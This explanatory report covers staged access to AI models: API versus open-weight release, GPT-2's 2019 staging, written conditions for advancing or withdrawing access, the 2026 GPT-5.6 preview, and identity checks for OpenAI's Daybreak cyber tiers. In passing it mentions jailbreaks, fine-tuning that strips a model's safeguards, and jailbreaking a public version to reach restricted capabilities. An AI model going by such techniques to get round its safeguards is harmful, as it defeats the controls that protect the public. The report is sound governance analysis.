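# Designing staged access to AI models so that it can still be withdrawn

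## Model access, open weights and what can be taken back

A company that has trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model can let other people use it in several ways, some of which leave the company with far more control than others. For example, it can run the model on its own servers and answer requests, or publish the model as a file for anyone to download. Many developers use staged access, which means they start with limited access and widen it in planned steps, with conditions for moving on, holding or going back. Going back is difficult because it depends on what the developer has already released.

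A model's weights are the most important thing that can leave its developer's control. They are the numbers the model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power to run it can use the model, study it, train it further and share it without permission.

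Most customers of the large AI companies never receive that file. They get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often loosely call such models "open source". Bengio and colleagues point out that most of these releases leave out the training code and data, and that some, such as Meta's Llama models, carry restrictive licences. The licence hardly matters for withdrawal, because it may give the developer grounds to sue but doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

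### Levels of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at five years of generative systems and sorted their releases into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues have a similar list with seven rows. It has no row for staged release, but it splits API access by whether customers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) and full openness by whether the licence restricts use. The list below merges the two. The examples come from the 2026 report, except for GPT-NeoX, which comes from the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

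| Level | What the user gets | Example | Do the weights leave the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | No |
| Hosted | An app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) | No |
| API | Answers to requests sent by code | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | No |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus further training on the provider's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No |
| Downloadable (open-weight) | The weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | Yes |
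| Open with use restrictions | Weights, data and code under a limiting licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Yes |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code without restrictions | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) | Yes |

People in the field often call everything in the first four rows "closed", which can confuse newcomers because the public uses several of those models.

Staged release doesn't quite fit in Solaiman's list because it describes a schedule, which can include any of the other levels. OpenAI staged its language model GPT-2 by publishing the weights of larger and larger versions. Stability AI began with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Both plans count as staged, but only Stability AI's began with a version that the company could switch off.

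Gating, which limits access to applicants who meet stated conditions, is a separate choice, because a developer can gate either a service or the weights themselves. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives the example of Meta, which gated the weights of its first LLaMA model by giving them to academic researchers and others case by case. Solaiman considers gated downloads unreliable, because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot see an approved user forwarding a file, but says the gate is still a barrier to sharing. With a gated service, the developer can also end the access of someone it has already let in.

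### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is the source of the term "structured access", which means letting people use a model without giving them the model itself. The paper starts by observing that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work on the right computer. Publishing the weights hands over both, whereas running the model on a server lets the developer lend out the tool and keep the file.

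Shevlane describes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purpose, and which capabilities are available. Some are built into the software, such as a filter on the answers, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by retraining the model or building another version of it. The two sets depend on each other, because a safety filter on a downloaded model works only until somebody removes it.

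OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API in 2020, an early case of staged access. It approved users and sorted their projects, treating keyword extraction as generally safe, banning spam, and judging social media posts case by case. It could watch how people used the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

Shevlane argues that publishing most of a system and holding back the dangerous part rarely achieves a similar result when the technology has both good and bad uses. One example is DialoGPT, a chatbot by Microsoft researchers. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose, so no amount of information would have enabled only the good uses.

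Structured access is possible without a server. Software on a user's own machine can require a licence key that expires, which would in theory let the developer revoke a local copy. Weights can also be made to work only in combination with a secret key. But Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle", because the user owns the computer and the developer cannot see what happens on it.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model gives each person freedom to use it without giving anyone a say over how others use it. That seems right, but it does little for a hospital that cannot send patient records to someone else's server, or for a researcher whose method needs the weights. Shevlane's partial answer for the researcher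 is that outsiders could send in their analysis tools, and the developer could run them on the private model and return the results. Bengio and colleagues think that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may well outweigh the added risk.

### Four things a release exposes

If a developer finds a problem with a model it offers through an API, whether it can withdraw the model depends on what it wants to take back: the running service, copies of the weights, outputs that users have already obtained, or the knowledge that the capability is achievable.

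The developer can withdraw the running service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists most of what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The host can therefore withdraw one user's access, one capability, or the whole model, and can do so quickly. Solaiman notes that Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

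Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can reverse an open release. Their statement is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models openly, co-wrote the framework. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also fix it for every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it.

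Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. But this doesn't help the developer recall a published model, and the group able to misuse it can grow as hardware gets cheaper.

A developer can also lose control of weights it never chose to publish. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they thought that security at AI companies might not stop sophisticated attackers. A plan for staged access that relies on keeping the weights private therefore depends on how good that security is.

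Closing an account also doesn't take back the outputs a user has saved. This doesn't matter for most outputs, but it does for newly discovered software flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can find flaws nobody knew about, and a user who has collected some keeps them after losing access to the model. Repairing the affected machines makes such a flaw worthless to an attacker, but the AI developer usually doesn't control those machines.

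A user can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train a new model on them, transferring some of the original's abilities. The general technique is called distillation; Shevlane uses the term "model stealing" and suggests limiting it with quotas on requests. Quotas slow the collection, but they don't affect answers the user has already stored or a model trained on them.

A developer also cannot withdraw the knowledge that a capability is achievable. Once the capability has been demonstrated, a rival laboratory no longer has to gamble that an approach will work. This exposes much less than releasing the weights, because the rival still has to do the work, and how long that takes varies a good deal. The developer can also make replication harder by keeping private the components that Solaiman lists as making it easier, including the training code, the configuration settings and a technical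 paper on the training process. Even then, showing what the model does reveals that the capability is possible.

The four exposures also happen at different speeds. The announcement reveals the capability, even if only ten people have access. Outputs accumulate as users are added and time passes. The weights, if they get out, are exposed all at once. An early stage with a few vetted users therefore limits the outputs that strangers can collect and keeps the weights with the developer, but it offers almost no protection against competitors learning what is feasible.

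### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is an early and unusually well documented case of staged release. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the company's own account. OpenAI had four versions of the model, which differed in their number of parameters, or weights. It published the version with 124 million parameters when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

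At each of these stages, OpenAI released the model as a download, so it could withhold the next version but could not take back the ones already released. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because holding back the larger sizes is an imprecise way of controlling how people use a model, and because OpenAI had no controls on modification. Four universities (Cornell, Oregon, Texas at Austin, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies) studied the model as partners, some under a contract that barred them from passing it on and required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. In May, OpenAI also published sample texts from all four versions so that others could build detectors, months before it released the weights of the two largest.

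Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and studied whether people and software could recognise the model's text. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They attributed the discussion to press attention and judged that those involved understood little of the technology. They acknowledged that state-sponsored groups are much harder to observe.

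The results on detection were mixed. A simple classifier recognised text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest. But when the partners at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, an existing detector, GROVER, became much less accurate on the text it generated.

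Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed fake news stories written with the model. Readers found hand-picked samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355 and 774 million ones. On this measure, most of the increase in risk came with the August release, and the final release added little.

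Meanwhile, others were replicating GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version and said he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had little warning of such work. Solaiman and colleagues write that they were largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had progressed, and that before the announcement they did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish comparable systems.

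*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) later described the staging as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. OpenAI did use the nine months for that sort of work. It is much less clear whether the delay prevented any harm. Little misuse came to light, but that may be because spammers had little use for the model, since in 2019 it was still difficult to get convincing messages out of it without close supervision.

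In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues reported seeing useful applications and minimal evidence of planned misuse, which gave them the confidence to publish the full model. They thought staging mainly affected attackers of low and moderate skill, and they expected the skill needed to fall over time. They recommended better frameworks for release decisions, shared arrangements for risk analysis, and more communication between laboratories about upcoming releases. They wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2 because OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller version, and motivated people could replicate the rest. Gokaslan and Cohen had announced their replication in August, three months before OpenAI published its largest model.

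## Setting the stages and the conditions for moving between them

A developer that wants to be able to withdraw access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2, must start with the stages it can reverse. The full sequence has eight stages: the developer's own staff, outside testers, a small vetted group, a wider group of verified users, general API access, fine-tuning access, weights for approved recipients, and open weights. Few models go through all eight, and a company that never wants to hand over its weights can stop at fine-tuning.

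| Stage | Who holds a copy of the weights | How fast the developer can end access | What remains afterwards | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | At once | Outputs that staff have saved | All use, if it keeps logs |
| Outside testers | The developer, unless the testers run the model themselves | At once, on its own servers | Test results, including successful attacks | Requests and answers, unless the tests are secret |
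| Small vetted group | The developer and any cloud partner | At once, for one customer or all | Outputs, including software flaws the model found | Requests and answers from known customers |
| Wider verified access | The developer and any cloud partner | At once, for any account it has identified | More outputs, in more hands | Requests and answers, mostly through automated monitoring |
| General API access | The developer and any cloud partner | At once, but customers' products stop working | Outputs, and models trained on them | Requests and answers, but often not who the customer's own users are |
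| Fine-tuning access | The developer and any cloud partner | At once, including customised versions | Outputs, models trained on them, and the customer's training examples | Training examples, requests and answers |
| Weights for approved recipients | Each recipient | As fast as the recipients delete their copies | Any copy that a recipient kept or passed on | What recipients report |
| Open weights | Anyone | Never | Every copy and modified version | Public copies and indirect signs of use |

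"At once" means that the developer has the technical means to end access immediately. Deciding to use them can take much longer.

The main dividing line between stages is the first handover of weights, because until then the developer can end access on its own. Afterwards, withdrawal depends on every recipient deleting the weights and on nobody having copied them first. A contract can require deletion, but the developer can't easily check that a recipient has complied.

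The first handover can also come earlier than the sequence suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tests new models for the US government. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI's agreements with them support testing in classified environments. If a developer sends weights to a government computer for such a test, the first handover happens while the model is still with outside testers, and the version handed over may be the most dangerous one the developer has.

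Fine-tuning comes late in the sequence because customers can use it to train a model to stop behaving safely. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the provider's fine-tuning service. The stage is still reversible because the provider can detect such an attempt and delete the result, but the provider has to inspect training examples as well as conversations.

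Z.AI followed a shorter version of the sequence with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access and an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Conditions written in advance

A stage protects people only if what the developer learns during it can change what happens next. Before each stage starts, the developer should therefore write down what evidence would let it move to the next stage, what would make it stay at the current stage or return to an earlier one, who decides, and how long it must monitor use before moving on. These conditions are easier to agree on before the launch, when no customers are waiting for the next stage.

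The European Union's code for general-purpose AI has some of the most detailed public rules on setting stages and the conditions for moving between them. The European Commission says that the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, since providers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI from 2 August 2026, including by ordering model recalls.

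Measure 5.1 of the code lists "staging the access to the model" as one of eight examples of safety mitigations. It illustrates this with limiting API access to vetted users, "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", and not offering the weights for download at first. A provider must choose mitigations appropriate for its model and distribution method, but it does not have to stage a release. The phrase about monitoring is useful because it ties wider access to what the provider has observed rather than to a date.

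Other parts of the code come closer to written conditions. Providers define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin in case their tests have missed something or their safeguards fail. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also report to the EU's AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for proceeding would no longer hold. A developer could turn those conditions almost directly into a list of signals for stepping back.

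Evidence for moving a model to the next stage has to apply to that stage. A model may have a clean record behind an API because filters caught the bad requests. That record is poor evidence that its weights are safe to publish, because the filters stay on the server. Tse and colleagues recommend testing a candidate for open-weight release in the most dangerous form a well-resourced attacker could produce, with its safeguards trained away. They also recommend re-testing the affected parts whenever the release method changes. In their view, a capability that is tolerable in a hosted model can be over the limit in a downloadable one. They sort candidates for open release into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) and a red zone (suspend it).

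If developers compare each release only with what is already available, every step can look small while the total risk grows. They should therefore check periodically whether their thresholds still make sense.

A hold should need weaker evidence than a step back, because it delays the developer but doesn't interrupt anyone's work. An unrepaired jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) would be a good reason to hold, and so would a monitoring failure, even if nothing bad has been found. Confirmed serious misuse, or a new test showing that the model is more capable than the developer thought, would justify going back a stage. Under the EU code, a provider in that position restricts, withdraws or recalls the model as necessary, adds safeguards, and repeats the risk assessment before proceeding.

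Somebody also needs the authority to act on these signals. If the only person who can delay a release is also responsible for its sales, that person will probably relax the conditions. One reasonable arrangement is to let a named safety lead pause a release without anyone else's approval, but require a second approval before it moves to the next stage.

A minimum observation period should be measured in usage as well as days, because a stage in which nobody uses the model produces no evidence. It also has to allow for harms that take time to appear. Someone who uses the model to find a software flaw may not exploit it for weeks, and the victim may take even longer to notice.

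Each stage should have a review on a fixed date, at which the person in charge has to advance, hold or step back and give reasons. Suppose instead that a plan has dates but no conditions, with the vetted group starting on 1 February and wider access on 1 March. By late February, testers have found a jailbreak and half of the vetted customers have barely used the model, but the plan doesn't make wider access depend on either. Anyone who wants to wait has to argue against a promise already made to customers, and if they lose, the stage has done little except delay the release by a month. With a condition but no date, a preview can drag on while its members have an advantage over everyone else.

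### Staging by capability

A developer can also widen access one capability at a time, so one model can be at two stages at once. Everyone might get to use it for ordinary programming, while only a vetted group can use it to attack a test network. This works when the model runs on a server because the developer can apply different safeguards to the same weights depending on the account.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how such safeguards fit together. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of misuse, check the answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account. Accounts can then have different permissions, so that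 defenders keep capabilities that OpenAI doesn't offer to everyone.

In September 2026, OpenAI used a split of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities under its own risk framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it planned to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so the restricted capability has its own stages.

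Anthropic had done something similar with two products built on one underlying model. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Fable 5 was for wide public use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted.

Staging access by capability as well as by user makes far fewer people wait than staging by user alone. A translator or an accountant gains nothing from a delay meant to keep hackers away. Staging by capability also makes withdrawal less disruptive, because the developer can switch off one capability and leave the service running.

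However, the barrier works only as well as the safeguards that separate the two versions. Someone who jailbreaks the general version may gain capabilities meant for the vetted group. The safeguards also have to distinguish between similar requests, since a defender and an attacker may both ask the model to find a flaw in a program. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate work for this reason. Developers cannot maintain the split after an open release, because users can then remove the safeguards.

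### The US executive order and the GPT-5.6 preview

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". These are models whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold set through classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A participating developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

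In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although several news reports describe them as coming before public release. The government is therefore an outside tester in the sequence above, with a say in who joins the small vetted group. The order has no rule on when general access may begin. The length of the 30-day window was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

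The window is a time limit without a condition. The order does not specify any test result that would require a developer to hold the model back, so a developer could receive alarming results on day 29 and still go ahead on day 31. A voluntary scheme could hardly include such a requirement.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the framework existed. The most capable of its three models is Sol. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the models in a limited preview to a small group of partners, through the API and its coding tool, Codex. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them. The government approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). Two weeks before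 the announcement, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government order, which reminded OpenAI what officials could do.

CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three would go on general release on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the company also began expanding preview access globally straight away.

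It isn't clear who made the decision. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. Quartz (2026), however, describes a "government-curated access list" that went beyond the voluntary scheme in the order. The order does provide for choosing partners jointly, so the list was not a complete departure from it. But there was no published account of how officials chose the partners, or of what could have delayed access for the rest of the public.

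OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. TechCentral quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

OpenAI had a commercial interest in selling the model sooner, and a 13-day delay does not seem like much to ask for a model with new hacking abilities. The objection about picking customers is stronger, because access to a leading model is valuable and a secret list with no published criteria lets officials favour some companies over others.

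OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Thirteen days is probably enough to answer the second question, since a security team whose requests keep getting wrongly blocked will complain within hours.

Rare problems are much harder to find than common ones. Suppose 20 customers use the model every day for 13 days, which makes 260 customer-days, and each customer has the same chance *p* of running into a particular serious problem on any given day. The chance that the problem appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^260. This is about 93% if *p* is 1 in 100, but only about 23% if *p* is 1 in 1,000.

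Even if the preview had produced no cases, OpenAI could only have concluded, with 95% confidence, that *p* is below about 1 in 87. With 10,000 customers, a rate just under that would still produce more than 100 cases a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 1,000 customer-days, OpenAI would have needed about 3,000 customer-days, which is 150 days with 20 customers or 13 days with 230. A larger preview group would therefore have helped as much as a longer preview.

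This calculation is crude, because a customer may be one small team or thousands of employees. It is also too optimistic about misuse, because officials and OpenAI picked partners they trusted, and how those partners use a model is little guide to what criminals would do with it. Paid testers and automated programs provided better evidence about misuse by attacking the safeguards. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and it had human testers continue attacking the model during the preview.

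On the day the preview began, OpenAI promised general availability "in the coming weeks." Its announcement included no conditions for changing that plan, such as a rate of wrongly blocked requests or a kind of successful attack. OpenAI may have had such conditions internally.

The government finished its framework in August but decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration had not explained when testing would begin. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also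 unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether any foreign governments would qualify.

There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret, since attackers could learn from a published benchmark which capabilities the government worries about most. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners or for what happens after a bad result. Smaller developers can't plan their own stages around these rules without knowing them.

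### Release playbooks and tiers run by regulators

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers of open-weight models prepare a "staged-release playbook". Most models would still be open to everyone. When a model exceeds a defined safety threshold but is clearly useful to science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it. The proposal borrows from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give trusted users access to sensitive data and hold them to security standards. Researchers who don't need to download the weights could instead use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

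The developer can close the sandbox if something goes wrong but can't recall downloaded weights, so it should offer the sandbox first and keep downloads for research that can't be done without the weights. Özcan and colleagues concede that such arrangements take continuing investment and monitoring, which may be a lot to ask of a company that gives its models away.

MAIAM proposes taking the decision away from developers and sets out three tiers of access. Tier 1 is for learning and offers deliberately limited models, which can be fully open and used anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as models become more capable. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier. Vetted organisations could use these under full logging, but nobody could publicly download them.

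A regulator would assign a system's tier based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record. The system goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A fairly ordinary model could therefore be placed in Tier 3 if it runs for long periods with authority to act on its own, and a company couldn't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. The regulator can place a system one tier higher until the developer shows that its safeguards work. A staged release needs written conditions like this one, checked by someone other than the developer.

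The two proposals differ mostly on whether developers can be trusted to apply their own thresholds. MAIAM describes self-assessment as fast but unverified, and thresholds set in law as authoritative but slow and coarse. It prefers an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute. Özcan and colleagues also want such institutes to develop thresholds and testing methods, but they would let the developer run the release. They note that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, which gives some support to MAIAM's position.

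Independent assignment would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, and published criteria would have answered much of Altman's complaint about GPT-5.6. However, the regulator would have to keep up with frequent releases, and its decisions would bind only developers within its reach. To address this, MAIAM proposes an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules that let computers exchange data. But companies adopt internet standards because their products would be useless if they couldn't connect to anyone else's, whereas a developer can gain customers by ignoring an access tier that its competitors respect.

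## Verifying who gets access

Someone has to decide which applicants belong in each access tier. Banks have to vet new clients in a similar way, and AI developers have borrowed their term for these checks, know-your-customer (KYC) controls. A full procedure has eight steps. The checker identifies the applicant, finds out who controls it, checks what it wants the model for, assigns a tier, restricts access to particular accounts and networks, monitors whether the use fits the stated purpose, periodically verifies the customer again, and removes customers who no longer qualify.

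OpenAI follows most of these steps in its Daybreak programme, which widens access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. The programme gives approved security workers models that refuse fewer requests about hacking. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers: Blue for general defensive work, and Red for jobs such as penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes it as a version of Astra trained to find software flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them.

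### Identity, control and purpose

Asking for an email address and a payment card is the cheapest way to identify someone, but it shows little more than that the person can pay. A government identity document and a live photograph link the account to a real person, but the checker then has to handle sensitive data and will turn away some people whose documents it can't read. An organisation can prove that it exists with its registration papers and web domain, but the checker still has to confirm that the applicant works there.

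According to OpenAI's help page, individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, secure their account with a physical key and then pass an identity check, and even then approval is not guaranteed. Anthropic asks some users of its Claude models for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, announced with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, for security professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block.

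The checker also has to find out who controls an organisation, because a registered company can be a front for someone who would fail the check as an individual. It can ask the applicant to declare its owners, look them up in public registers, or pay a specialist firm to trace them. Declarations cost almost nothing but won't catch anyone willing to lie. Registers vary in quality by country. Tracing owners across several countries can take weeks, so it makes sense to reserve it for the most dangerous tiers. According to OpenAI's help page, its reviewers may ask for "verification or trust information", which could include ownership, but the page doesn't specify.

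Purpose is harder to check than identity, since a penetration tester and a criminal can describe their work in the same words. A developer can accept a written statement, ask for evidence such as a client's permission to test a network, or have a known organisation vouch for the applicant. Evidence takes staff time to read, and many clients insist on confidentiality. Even an unverified statement is useful because the developer can later compare it with what the customer does. Daybreak applicants may have to describe the defensive work they plan, and customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which seems likely to favour large firms.

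### Who does the checking

A developer that does these checks itself can compare what applicants claim with how they use the model. But it has to build expertise in identity documents and company ownership, and it earns money from the applicants it accepts. OpenAI's rule that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee Daybreak access is a good one, although OpenAI, as the seller, still decides who gets access.

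Customers may also get access through a cloud provider. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers a model for each Daybreak tier. A cloud provider already knows who pays for its servers, but it may know much less than the developer about what suspicious use of a particular model looks like. If the two companies don't share customer identities, someone the developer has removed could keep using the model through the cloud provider.

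An outside verification company can spread its costs over many clients, and applicants don't have to give their passports to an AI developer. However, its store of documents is attractive to thieves, and the company cannot judge whether a request for attack code is reasonable. It makes sense for the outside company to establish identity and for the developer to judge purpose and monitor use.

In their 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power do the checks instead. The US government would require these companies to identify customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would adjust the threshold over time and try to avoid burdening other customers. One advantage over restricting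 chip sales is that a provider can suspend rented computing at any time.

The scheme mainly covers people who train powerful models, so it can't replace a developer's checks on people who use one through an API. But it could also cover someone the developer can't check, who downloads open weights and rents many chips to retrain them. The threshold is a weakness here, because misusing a finished model can take far less computing power than training one.

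### Tiers that favour defenders

Once the checker knows who is applying and what they want, it has to choose a tier. Having only a few tiers keeps the process simple but groups people who need help reading malware with people who write working attacks. Each additional tier adds a review and a wait.

Shaun Ee, Chris Covino and colleagues set out principles for this choice in *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report on "differential access", which means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Their three approaches get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. Even under the strictest approach, they would give defenders priority, because attackers may later obtain similar capabilities and defenders need time to prepare. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan similarly calls for equipping trusted defenders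 faster than adversaries can adapt.

This reasoning assumes that the developer can tell defenders from attackers and that attackers don't already have something just as good.

Daybreak's tiers change both which models a customer can use and how often those models refuse. As of late November 2026, the main options were:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
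| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Red allows far more of the most dangerous work than Blue does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% through Red. Blue removes the separate filters around Sol, but Sol's training still makes it refuse most of these requests.

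GPT-6 Cyber adds another stage within Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI would extend the model to all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", and that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them the same day. Over two weeks later, GPT-6 Cyber still required its own approval. This approach is sensible because a customer's record with the older model gives OpenAI some evidence for deciding whether to trust that customer with the newer one.

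### Binding access and watching its use

Approving a person or company does little if anyone with the password can use the account. A developer can limit access to a device, a group of named employees, a software project or a network. Individual users of OpenAI's Daybreak need a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to sign in. OpenAI also disables password sign-in and the usual email recovery for these users, so anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account.

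According to OpenAI's onboarding guide, organisations that are Red customers must use single sign-on, which makes staff log in through their employer's own system. GPT-6 Cyber's API also requires by default an allowlist of IP addresses, the numbers that identify where on the internet a request comes from. A stolen API key therefore won't work from an address that isn't on the list. The allowlist is inconvenient for staff who travel, and it doesn't stop an employee from misusing the model at the office.

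Daybreak is also off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on for particular users or projects. Customers may not resell access or connect Daybreak to products that outsiders use. These rules limit how many people can misuse one approval, but they make more work for the administrator.

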